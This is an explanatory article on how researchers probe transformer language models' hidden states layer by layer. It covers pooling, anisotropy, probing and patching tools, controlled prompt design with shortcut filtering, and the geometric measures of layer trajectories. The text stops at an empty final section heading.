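# Probing how transformer layers process meaning, word form, analogy, multi-step reasoning and ambiguous words

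## Layers, hidden states and the five kinds of processing

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It consists of a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3, and after each layer it holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for every piece of the input. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of parameters that determine how one layer's vectors become the next layer's. Researchers therefore study the vectors to learn what happens between input and output. They often feed a model a small set of carefully built prompts, record the vectors at each layer and compare them to learn where and how the model handles word meaning, word form, analogy, questions that take several steps, and words with more than one sense.

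### From tokens to hidden states

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design step by step. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a vector of fixed length, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 2,048 in the larger TinyLlama. This starting vector depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. The word *bank* has the same table entry whether it means the side of a river or a place to keep savings.

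Each layer then changes the vector twice. An attention block gathers information from other positions in the text and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward block processes the new vector on its own, without reference to any other position, and adds a result of its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h(i, l) for the vector of token i after layer l:

m(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + attention[h(1, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1)]

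h(i, l) = m(i, l) + feedforward[m(i, l)]

The vector h(i, l) is the token's *hidden state* at layer l, and layer 0 is the embedding. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it, so a hidden state is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and treats it as a communication channel between layers. Information that one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Finding a property in the states of layer 20 therefore doesn't show that layer 20 computed it, since layer 3 may have done so. Elhage and colleagues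 also point out that rotating the whole vector space, and every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour. A single coordinate of the residual stream thus has no fixed meaning, which is one reason to compare whole vectors by angle and distance, since rotation changes neither.

The attention term in the formula runs from token 1 to token i, so a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Without this restriction, called *causal attention*, a model in training to predict the next token would have access to the answer. The restriction matters a good deal for prompt studies. For example, only *The* precedes *bat* in both *The bat flew at night* and *The bat broke in two*, so the hidden state of *bat* is identical in the two sentences at every layer. Only the later tokens can carry the difference between the animal and the piece of wood. Only the last position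 has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) get round the restriction by feeding in the text twice and measuring only the second copy, whose tokens can attend to the complete first copy.

### Turning a prompt into something comparable

A prompt of ten tokens in a twelve-layer model yields 130 vectors, ten for the embedding and ten for each layer. To compare prompts, researchers usually reduce these to one vector per layer. *Mean pooling* averages the hidden states of all tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses it to compare translations, which seldom split into the same number of tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) keeps only the last token's state, treating it as a summary of the sequence. To study a single word, researchers can take the state of its token,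 or of its last token if the tokenizer has split the word.

Each choice has drawbacks. An average gives full weight to the opening tokens, whose states reflect almost none of the prompt. It also dilutes the word of interest, since *cat* makes up the whole average for the prompt *cat* but only about a quarter of it for *a large gray cat*. The last token's state can reflect the whole prompt, but the model also uses it to predict the next word, so it mixes information about the prompt with information about what comes next. Prompt length can distort comparisons too. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), the measured similarity between a programming language and English tracked the average length of the code samples, with rank correlations as strong as 0.88 in one model and 0.96 in another.

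Models also differ in depth. A layer's *relative depth* is its number divided by the model's total number of layers, so layer 6 of GPT-2 Small (12 layers), layer 11 of TinyLlama (22) and layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B (28) all have a relative depth of 0.5. This is a convention for plotting models on one axis, and the architecture does not guarantee that layers at the same relative depth do the same processing.

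The usual measure of the distance between two states is *cosine distance*, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths, and Liu and colleagues criticise much of the geometric literature for this omission.

Cosine distance has a further weakness because models' hidden states crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out evenly in all directions, a tendency known as *anisotropy*. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the average cosine similarity between two random words in GPT-2's last layer is almost 1. Newer models show the same crowding, but it varies differently across layers. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports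 average similarities between random pairs above 0.85 at mid-depth in all five model families it measured, and of 0.99 or more in some layers of two of them. In four of the five, the average similarity drops sharply over the final two layers.

A similarity of 0.95 between two synonyms therefore means little without the figure for unrelated words at the same layer. Changes across layers are just as hard to interpret, because prompts can seem to move together or apart only because the cone has narrowed or widened. A common correction is to subtract the average state from every vector before measuring angles. For example, the invented states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

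### Five kinds of processing

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) ran 150 prompts of these five kinds through three small models. The examples below come from their unreviewed preprint, *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*.

| Kind of processing | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | *cat*, *eagle*, *dolphin* against *sedan*, *ferry* | Grouping different words by category |
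| Changed wording, same meaning | *cat* against *the cat* | Setting aside a difference in form |
| Analogy | *king is to queen as man is to* | Finding a relation and applying it to a new word |
| Multi-step question | *All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins* | Combining two statements to reach a third |
| Ambiguous word in two contexts | *I walked along the river bank* against *I deposited money at the bank* | Picking a sense from the surrounding words |

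Pandey and colleagues apply the second label loosely, because their set includes *a large gray cat*, which adds meaning as well as words. Other researchers study form through grammar. For example, *walk* and *walked* share a meaning, while *walked* and *jumped* share a tense, and researchers can test which similarity a given layer reflects more strongly.

Researchers compare these kinds of processing because they expect each to need a different amount of context and computation. The embedding table alone could place *cat* nearer to *eagle* than to *sedan*. Interpreting an ambiguous word requires at least one other word from its context. Solving an analogy or a multi-step question seems to require intermediate results. Attention at each layer reads only what the previous layer produced, so a look-up that depends on the result of another has to happen at a later layer.

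Very small models show what depth adds. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance *Obama* after *Barack*. One attention layer adds patterns that link the current token to a single earlier one. They find induction heads only when there are two attention layers. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

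A prompt that looks like reasoning to a person may not take many steps inside a large model. For example, the king and queen analogy is so common in print that a model might complete it from memory. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether the five kinds of processing differ in depth or geometry.

### Tools for reading and testing hidden states

Distances between hidden states show that a model processes two prompts differently, but not what the states contain or whether the model uses that information. Researchers have developed other tools for those questions.

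A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to test whether they encode a property. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran sentences through 25 models, recorded the hidden state of a target word at every layer, and trained classifiers on each layer to predict the word's dictionary form and its grammatical features, such as tense. The accuracy at each layer indicates how easy the property is to recover there. Since a classifier may memorise its training words, they trained a second one on random labels and subtracted its accuracy. High accuracy after this correction shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it.

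The *logit lens* shows which next word the model would predict from the hidden state of a middle layer. It multiplies that state by the model's own output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and needs no training. A researcher can then follow the prediction as it forms from layer to layer. According to *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024), these readings are much less accurate in early layers and often hard to interpret. This is because the output matrix fits the states of the last layer.

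*Patchscopes* use the model itself to put its hidden states into words. The researcher takes a hidden state from one prompt, inserts it at a placeholder in a second prompt, such as the X in *Tell me facts about X*, and lets the model continue. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this with the final word of *Alexander the Great*. States from successive layers produced descriptions first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander. Only the hidden state is carried over, so nothing else from the first prompt can affect the description. However, the layers after the insertion can add their own knowledge, so a correct description does not prove that the state held all the information in it.

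*Activation patching* tests for cause and effect. The researcher runs two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and checks whether the output changes. If the state of *France* replaces that of *Japan* in *The capital of Japan is*, and the answer changes from Tokyo to Paris, the model's answer depends on that state at that layer. *Attention knockout* cuts a connection between tokens instead of replacing a state. For example, a researcher might stop *bank* from attending to *river* at layers 5 to 8 and check whether the output still reflects the right sense. Both methods can show that a state or a connection matters, but not what information the state contains.

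### The layer order reported for BERT

Much of the work on layers starts from a belief that took shape in 2019 around a model called BERT. BERT is also a transformer, but it learns by filling in masked words and reads the context on both sides of each token. Older language software was a pipeline that labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. For each of eight labelling tasks, they trained a series of probes, gave each successive probe access to one more layer, and measured how much the extra layer helped. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (such as who acts and who is acted upon) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The most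 important layers for a task fell at roughly the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, which is some evidence for aligning models by relative depth.

The order held on average but not in every sentence. In *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, the probes first classified *toronto* as a city. They changed the label to a sports team only after identifying *toronto* as the thing being smoked, so a decision about meaning corrected a simpler one. Tenney and colleagues also found that syntactic information is concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information is spread across nearly the whole network.

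In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) used ten probing tasks on the 12-layer model and similarly found surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Probes for sentence length were 96% accurate at layer 3 and 70% at layer 12. Probes for the top-level phrases of a sentence peaked at layer 7, and those for detecting a randomly replaced noun or verb were most accurate at layer 12. Some of the tasks the study counts as semantic fit this pattern less well. For example, probes for tense, which others class as word form, were already 82% accurate at layer 1 and rose only to 90%.

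Their clearest evidence that harder cases need more depth comes from subject-verb agreement, as in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. With no misleading noun between the subject and verb, layer 1 scored 91 out of 100 and the best layer, layer 8, scored 96. With four such nouns, layer 1 scored 20 and the best layer, layer 9, scored 49.

Later work complicates the 2019 order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found that the information for a single task is spread across different parts of the network. In the newer models Li and Subramani studied, grammatical form stays readable from the first layer to the last.

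## How the prompts are built

Any difference between two prompts can make their hidden states differ. A model may place *cat* closer to *eagle* than to *sedan* because cats and eagles are both animals, or because *sedan* is a rarer word. So researchers try to write prompts that differ in the property under study and in as little else as possible. This is fairly easy with grammar, where adding an *s* can turn a singular into a plural, but much harder with meaning, because a word usually takes on a new sense only when the words around it change too.

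### Minimal pairs, triplets and shared templates

The simplest design is the *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ in a single feature. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, credits Marvin and Linzen with introducing it in 2018 to test language models systematically. They tested subject-verb agreement and other points of grammar, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. BLiMP, a later collection, contains 67,000 such pairs. Researchers who study hidden states compare vectors instead of probabilities. For example, *The author laughed* and *The authors laughed* differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so any distance between the two states of *laughed* must come from that change.

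A minimal pair yields a distance but no yardstick, and a cosine distance of 0.05 may be large at one layer and small at another. A *triplet* adds a comparison. It consists of an anchor, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the words, and a distractor that keeps the words but changes the meaning:

- Anchor: *The company dismissed the lawyer*
- Paraphrase: *The firm sacked its attorney*
- Distractor: *The lawyer dismissed the company*

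Writing d for the cosine distance at layer l, a researcher can then compute:

score(l) = d(anchor, distractor) − d(anchor, paraphrase)

The score is positive where the states reflect meaning more than wording. With mean pooling, it cannot be positive at layer 0, because the anchor and the distractor contain the same tokens and so have the same average embedding. If it turns positive at layer 6, the model has used word order by that layer to separate two sentences that started with the same vector. Anisotropy shrinks both distances, since they come from the same layer, so the sign of the score is easier to compare across layers than its size.

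In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used triplets of short stories: a source, a target with the same underlying structure, and a distractor that shares many of the source's nouns. In one source-target pair, *water* corresponds to *air* and *house* to *lungs*. The model had to pick the analogous story in 360 questions. Lee and colleagues asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the target both times, so a model that always picked the first option would score zero.

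In the *shared template* design, all prompts in a family use the same frame, such as *A is to B as C is to*, and differ only in the words that fill it. The frame keeps length and word order nearly constant, so differences within a family must come from those words. But the shared frame also makes the prompts in a family similar to each other, which is a problem when researchers compare one family with another.

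A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that every distinct word has an embedding of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The prompts *King is to queen as man is to* and *Paris is to France as Rome is to* share only the frame words, with *is* and *to* appearing twice in each prompt and *as* once. If we add up the embeddings in each prompt, the dot product of the two sums is 2² + 2² + 1² = 9. Each sum has a squared length of 9 + 3 = 12, because the three other words add 1 each. The cosine similarity is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, before the model processes the prompts. A study might then find that analogies cluster tightly and attribute this to analogical reasoning, when the shared frame words alone could explain it.

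Using several templates per family reduces the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) wrote four wordings for each of the two facts in a two-step question and drew at random from the 16 combinations. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work relied too heavily on fixed templates and two-step questions, and they chose a dataset with several wordings per question and up to four steps.

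### Nuisance variables

Besides the template, several other features of a prompt can imitate the effect a researcher is looking for.

When two prompts differ in number of tokens, mean pooling can make the difference in length look like a difference in meaning. Each word contributes less to the average in a longer prompt, so *cat* has less weight in *a large gray cat* than it does alone.

Two sentences about savings are likely to share words such as *money*. The states of *bank* in the two sentences may then be close because both contain information from *money*, even if neither state encodes which sense of *bank* is meant.

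*Word frequency.* Models handle common names better than rare ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from a set of factual questions and decoded descriptions of them from the early layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model. The descriptions of rare subjects matched Wikipedia less well. If a study's analogies use famous names and its multi-step questions use obscure ones, a difference between the two kinds of prompt may reflect only how familiar the names are.

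When the tokenizer splits a word, the model needs several layers to reassemble it. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last token of *Paris Hilton*, layer 1 produced a description of a type of pasta, apparently because the token was only *ton*. Layers 2 to 4 produced descriptions of the hotel company, and layer 5 described the person. Researchers comparing split words with unsplit ones could easily mistake this reassembly for the model choosing between senses of a word. Tokenisation also affects output measurements. Katz notes that a model may divide its probability between variants such as *Paris* and *PARIS*, so the probability of one spelling can understate how strongly the model favours the answer.

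A word's state changes when its position and grammatical role change. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured this effect in Llama-3.2-3B using reordered sentences, such as *The cat chased the mouse* and *The mouse chased the cat*. The median cosine distance between a word's two states was 0.11 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.19 in late layers. For homonyms in two contexts, it was 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48.

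Word order alone therefore produced between a quarter and two fifths of the distance measured for homonyms. This control is limited because the reordered sentences keep the same words, whereas the homonym sentences usually have almost no other words in common. A stricter control would put a word with only one meaning into two unrelated sentences. Many of the homonyms also change part of speech, as in *The soup can is empty* and *I can help you tomorrow*, so part of their distance may reflect grammar.

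### Where the disambiguating cue stands

In a decoder, a cue that follows *bank* cannot affect its state. Scott and colleagues give *I went to the bank for money* and *I went to the bank for fishing* as an example of a pair for activation patching. The two sentences are identical up to and including *bank*, so the state of *bank* is identical at every layer, and copying it from one run to the other cannot change the output.

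Some of the pairs on their list for distance measurements have the same fault. *I need a pen for writing* and *I need a pen for pigs* passed validation for all three of their models. *The crane waded through the shallow water* and *The crane lifted the steel beam* passed for two. The sentences in each pair are identical up to and including the ambiguous word, so the distance between the two states of *pen*, or of *crane*, is always zero. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs with different next-word predictions, but the predictions at these words are identical too. These pairs presumably passed because the comparison took place later in the sentence, after the wording had diverged.

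If the cue to an ambiguous word's meaning comes after the word, the distance between the word's states in two sentences can have little to do with meaning. The states of *bank* differ between *The bank of the river was muddy* and *I need to go to the bank to deposit money*, but *river* and *deposit* come too late to affect them. The difference comes from the words before *bank*. *I need to go to the* may already favour the savings bank, but it also differs from *The* in length and grammar.

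Putting the cue first solves this problem. Scott and colleagues' list also has good examples of this, such as *The dog bark scares people* and *The tree bark feels rough*, where the cue comes just before the ambiguous word, which is in the same position in both sentences. Researchers who need a late cue can measure a later token or feed in the text twice. A set of sentences that works for BERT, which reads in both directions, may be useless for a decoder.

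### Testing for knowledge and shortcuts

A model may get a reasoning prompt right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the reasoning, so researchers use two filters to remove prompts where this happens. Lee and colleagues show both filters on the analogy *Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to*, whose answer is George Orwell.

The *knowledge filter* tests whether the model can supply each fact on its own. Lee and colleagues prompted it with *The author of Persuasion is* and *The author of 1984 is*. They dropped the item if the model could not name Orwell as the author of *1984*, because a failure to complete the analogy would then not show how well the model handles analogies.

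The *shortcut filter* removes analogies that the model can complete with part of the prompt missing. For *Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to*, Lee and colleagues tested the model without Jane Austen (*Persuasion is to as 1984 is to*) and then without the whole first pair (*1984 is to*). They dropped the analogy if the model still produced George Orwell, because it could have used a direct association between the book and its author.

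Yang and colleagues distinguish two sources of shortcuts. In their example, the model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born, by completing a sentence that ends in *the country of*. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But *Scarlett Johansson* and *United States* often appear in the same texts, so a model could link the two directly. It could also answer *United States* just because those words often follow *the country of*.

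To catch the second shortcut, Yang and colleagues replaced the actress with *the person* in one version of the prompt and left out the birth in another. They excluded an item if the model answered either version correctly. Lee and colleagues did not test for this shortcut, since both of their shortened prompts still contain *1984*. In an analogy about official languages, for instance, a model might answer *English* without using the country's name, and their filter would not detect it.

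A model may also fail on a shortened prompt such as *Persuasion is to as 1984 is to* because it is broken English, even though the shortcut still works in the full prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore guarded against direct associations by instead searching about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and removing every question whose starting name and answer appeared in the same document. By this test, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset about celebrities were open to the shortcut, including every question about the capital of a celebrity's country. The search cannot cover private training data, but it does not depend on how any particular model behaves.

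Shortcuts greatly affect results. When Yang and colleagues built a comparable set without these precautions, the models' measured success at combining facts was about three times as high.

### How many items survive

Most candidate prompts are filtered out. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chained facts into 1,104 two-step questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B gave both facts correctly. They did not test for shortcuts. Lee and colleagues started with Wikidata, a public database of facts, and discarded relations with several possible answers, such as *interested in*, and those that change over time, such as *head of state*. They generated about 50,000 analogies from the rest. Filtering left 3% to 5% of these, depending on the model, from which they drew 500 that the model completed correctly and 500 that it did not.

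Scott and colleagues excluded items mainly because of the requirements of activation patching. The two sentences in a pair had to produce different predictions, and the target word had to have the same tokenisation and position in both. From 190 candidate homonyms, they could use 156 to 167 pairs per model for distance measurements, which did not require matching positions, but only 66 to 86 for patching. For words with related senses, such as *mouse*, the number fell from 97 candidates to between 25 and 36.

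Liu and colleagues sorted the questions in MQuAKE, a public dataset, into three groups. A question is *correct* if the model answered it and every fact in it correctly, *incorrect* if the model got all the facts right but failed the full question, and *missing* if it failed the full question and at least one fact. For GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, 233 two-step questions were correct, 298 incorrect and 562 missing, compared with 42, 178 and 460 four-step questions. No group covers questions that a model answers correctly despite failing one of the facts, which would be the clearest signs of a shortcut.

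| Prompts | Starting number | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Homonym pairs for patching (Scott and colleagues) | 190 | 66 for GPT-2 Small, 74 for Llama-3.2-3B, 86 for Qwen2.5-32B |
| Two-step questions (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | 1,104 | 46 for Vicuna 13B |
| Analogies (Lee and colleagues) | About 50,000 | 1,733 for Llama-2-13B, 1,753 for Gemma-7B, 2,600 for Qwen2.5-14B |
| Two-step questions from MQuAKE, correct group (Liu and colleagues) | 1,093 for GPT-J, 1,330 for Llama 3 8B | 233 for GPT-J, 609 for Llama 3 8B |
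| Two-step questions (Yang and colleagues) | About 100,000 | 7,232 before filtering by model |

### What filtering costs

Filters that rely on a model's own answers give each model a different test set. GPT-J's 233 two-step questions and Llama 3 8B's 609 are probably not equally hard, because the stronger model has the facts for more obscure questions. If the two models appear to use different layers, the difference in questions may be the reason. Yang and colleagues avoid this by comparing models only on items that pass the filter for every model. This makes the test set smaller, and the weakest model largely determines which items remain.

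Filtering can also select for the effect under study. Scott and colleagues kept a pair only if the next-word predictions in its two contexts differed enough, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all tokens, where P and Q are a token's probabilities in the two contexts, and it is zero when the predictions are identical. The minimum was 0.5 for distance measurements and 1.0 for patching, and patching pairs also had to share fewer than 40% of their most likely next tokens. The model's output therefore differs between the two contexts in every remaining pair. Researchers can use these pairs to study how a difference develops across layers, but not to estimate how often models distinguish the two senses.

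The same applies to studies that examine only correct answers. If an intermediate step is readable in 60% of the successes, that figure means little without the rate among failures. Lee and colleagues' equal samples of 500 successes and 500 failures allow this comparison, although they don't reflect how often the models succeed. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, completed 1,478 of its 2,600 analogies correctly.

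Filtering changes the mix of questions in a dataset. In 33 of Ghandeharioun and colleagues' 46 questions, the first step goes from a food to its country of origin. The 46 questions cover only eight combinations of relations, and two of those have a single question each. In Yang and colleagues' set, the unstated intermediate answer is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%), and 4,484 of them ask who won something, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year a person was born. The best models did far better when the intermediate answer was a country, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects their performance on years.

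### A worked item set

The eight sentences below avoid most of these faults. They use one ambiguous word, *bank*, in two senses and two templates. *Hotel*, which has only one sense, is the control.

| Word and context | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *bank*, water | *The boat reached the bank* | *They fished from the bank* |
| *bank*, money | *The thief reached the bank* | *They borrowed from the bank* |
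| *hotel*, water | *The boat reached the hotel* | *They fished from the hotel* |
| *hotel*, money | *The thief reached the hotel* | *They borrowed from the hotel* |

Every sentence has five words, with the cue second and the target last. The word just before the target is always *the*. A researcher would still have to check that each word is a single token in the model being studied and replace any that isn't. The two templates use different cue words, because repeating *boat* in both would make the water sentences similar simply because they shared a word.

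The measurement compares states of the same word across the two templates. For *bank*, the same-sense distance is the average of two comparisons, *boat* with *fished* and *thief* with *borrowed*. The different-sense distance is the average of *boat* with *borrowed* and *thief* with *fished*. All four comparisons cross from one template to the other, so the change of template adds about the same amount to both averages. Subtracting one from the other largely removes it:

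separation(word) = different-sense distance − same-sense distance

Suppose that at some layer the different-sense distance for *bank* is 0.32 and the same-sense distance is 0.20, a separation of 0.12. The control word, *hotel*, keeps its meaning but may also show some separation, because a hotel that people fish from is likely to be by the water. If its distances are 0.22 and 0.18, its separation is 0.04. Subtracting this from the figure for *bank* leaves 0.08, rather than 0.12, as the estimated separation due to the choice of sense.

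A late cue is useful for testing the code. The state of *bank* should be the same in *We saw the bank from the boat* and *We saw the bank from the office*, apart from rounding errors. A larger difference would mean the program is reading the wrong token.

The set still has flaws. *Thief* is less common than *boat*, and *They borrowed from the hotel* is an unusual sentence. Because *bank* is the only ambiguous word, a result might also be peculiar to it. More cue words would help with the difference in frequency, and testing other homonyms in the same way would show whether the result holds more widely.

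## Geometric hypotheses and what their measures mean

To test an idea about a model using its hidden states, a researcher must first predict what pattern the states should show. Pandey and colleagues make one prediction for each of their five prompt families. For every prompt, they order the mean-pooled vectors from the embedding to the last layer. This *layer path*, which they call a trajectory, has 13 points in GPT-2 Small and 29 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers describe the joint activity of many neurons as a moving point and have found that the curvature of its path varies with task complexity.

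| Prompts | Prediction | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Words from one category | They draw together in the middle and late layers | Convergence index |
| Rewordings | They become more alike with depth | Stability |
| Analogies | The path bends more than for rewordings | Mean turning angle |
| Multi-step questions | The path bends most, and is longer than for single words or rewordings | Mean turning angle and path length |
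| Ambiguous word in two contexts | The two paths separate at a consistent depth | Distance between the two states |

Pandey and colleagues expect reasoning to bend the path because they take the turning angle as a sign of how much computation a task needs, but the definition of an angle doesn't guarantee that connection. The older idea that an analogy forms a parallelogram of word vectors concerns a single layer, so it doesn't predict a bend between layers.

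### Path length and turning angle

Write h(l) for a prompt's pooled vector after layer l, and L for the number of layers. The step that layer l adds to the path is:

v(l) = h(l) − h(l − 1)

Path length is the sum of the lengths of all the steps:

length = |v(1)| + |v(2)| + … + |v(L)|

The turning angle is the angle between one step and the next:

angle(l) = arccos[ v(l) · v(l + 1) / (|v(l)| × |v(l + 1)|) ]

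A path with L steps has L − 1 turning angles, and Pandey and colleagues call their average curvature. An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, and 180 degrees means it reverses.

For example, a path through the points (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (2,1) has the steps (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0). Each step has length 1, so the path length is 3. The dot product of each step with the next is 0, so both turns, and their average, are 90 degrees. Doubling all the coordinates would double the length and leave the angles unchanged. Path lengths are therefore hard to compare between models whose vectors differ in size.

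In a transformer, each step is the vector one layer adds to the residual stream, averaged over the tokens. A small turning angle means two successive layers add vectors in similar directions. A large angle may mean the second layer adds a new kind of information, or only that it cancels what the first layer added.

The average angle also doesn't depend on where the path ends. The path through (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1) has the same length and average angle as the example above, but it ends 1 unit from its start instead of 2.24. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the path length divided by the straight-line distance from start to end. This ratio is 1 for a straight path, 1.34 for the first example and 3 for the second. That study follows individual words and leaves out the embedding, whereas Pandey and colleagues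 start from the embedding to include the whole change from input to output.

### Chance values of the turning angle

An average turning angle needs a chance value for comparison, and there are two candidates.

Suppose first that every step points in a random direction, independent of the others. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, this is 0.036, or about 2 degrees from a right angle. Independent steps therefore turn by about 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians.

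Now suppose instead that the points are random, and call three successive ones a, b and c. If each has length r and they are nearly at right angles to each other, then:

(b − a) · (c − b) = b·c − b·b − a·c + a·b ≈ −r²

|b − a|² ≈ |c − b|² ≈ 2r²

The cosine is −r²/(2r²), or −1/2, so the angle is 120 degrees (2.09 radians). The angle is larger than 90 degrees because the first step ends at the point b and the second starts there, which means b enters the two steps with opposite signs.

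Shuffling the layers of a real path gives the same average turn of 120 degrees, whatever the path's shape. Any three points form a triangle, and the turn at the middle point is 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle there. Shuffling makes each of the three points equally likely to come in the middle. The triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, so they average 60 degrees and the turns average 120. In the first toy path, for example, the first three points form a triangle with angles of 45, 90 and 45 degrees, so the possible turns are 135, 90 and 135 degrees, which average 120.

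This limits what a shuffle can test. Pandey and colleagues use shuffling as a control and expect it to make curvature uninformative. But shuffling pulls the curvature of every prompt family towards 120 degrees, so it would erase a difference caused by prompt length just as it would erase one caused by reasoning. The averages they report for unshuffled paths, 0.27 to 0.83 radians (15 to 48 degrees), are far below both chance values. For averages this low, successive layers would have to add vectors in quite similar directions.

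The choice of chance value also matters when researchers count turns. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) sorts the turns in a word's path through the layers by whether they exceed 90 degrees, and compares these paths with synthetic paths built from random unit vectors. About half the turns in a synthetic path exceed 90 degrees if the vectors are the steps between points, but almost all do if the vectors are the points themselves.

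### Comparing layers and prompts

*Adjacent-layer cosine similarity* compares a prompt's vector with the same prompt's vector one layer later:

similarity(l) = cos[h(l), h(l + 1)]

Pandey and colleagues treat sharp drops in the cosine similarity between adjacent layers' representations as boundaries between phases of processing. This measure compares positions rather than the steps between them, so it can miss turns entirely. For example, the path through (10,0), (10,1) and (9,1) makes a right-angled turn, yet both adjacent similarities are above 0.99.

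*Stability* compares a prompt p with a rewording p′ at the same layer:

stability(l) = cos[h(l) for p, h(l) for p′]

Anisotropy inflates this value, so it needs a baseline from unrelated prompts.

The *convergence index* measures how tightly the members of a category cluster:

CI(l) = average distance to prompts outside the category − average distance within the category

The index can rise without the members of a category moving closer together. If the distance within a category stays at 0.5 while the distance to outsiders grows from 0.6 to 0.9, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.4. It would also rise if all distances grew by half, as they might where the cone of vectors widens. Researchers can check for both by reporting the two distances separately, along with their ratio.

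Some evidence also suggests that related prompts do not keep moving closer together with depth. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, clustered the last-token states of 9,181 exam questions on 57 subjects. When the prompt included five worked examples, the clusters in Llama-3-8B matched the subjects best at about layer 3 or 4 of 32, with a score of 0.82, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 a perfect match. In the later layers of fine-tuned models, the clusters matched the letter of the answer instead. Part of the early match may come from shared text, because prompts on the same subject drew their examples from a pool of only five. Without examples, the score stayed below 0.27.

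For ambiguous words, Pandey and colleagues measure the straight-line distance between two states after rescaling each to length 1. It is easy to convert to a cosine:

d² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2cos

A distance of 0.67, the average reported for GPT-2's last layer, corresponds to a cosine of about 0.78, or an angle of 39 degrees. The vectors for two senses at that distance still point in broadly similar directions. Cosine distance equals half the square of this distance, so a fivefold rise in the latter is a 25-fold rise in cosine distance. A growth factor therefore means little unless the researcher names the measure.

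The comparison also depends on which vectors are used. Pandey and colleagues describe taking the state of a single-token target such as *bank*, but they also describe averaging every prompt before storing it. Comparing averages means comparing the two *bank* prompts as whole sentences, which differ from layer 0 onwards because they contain different words.

### How the first token can dominate an average

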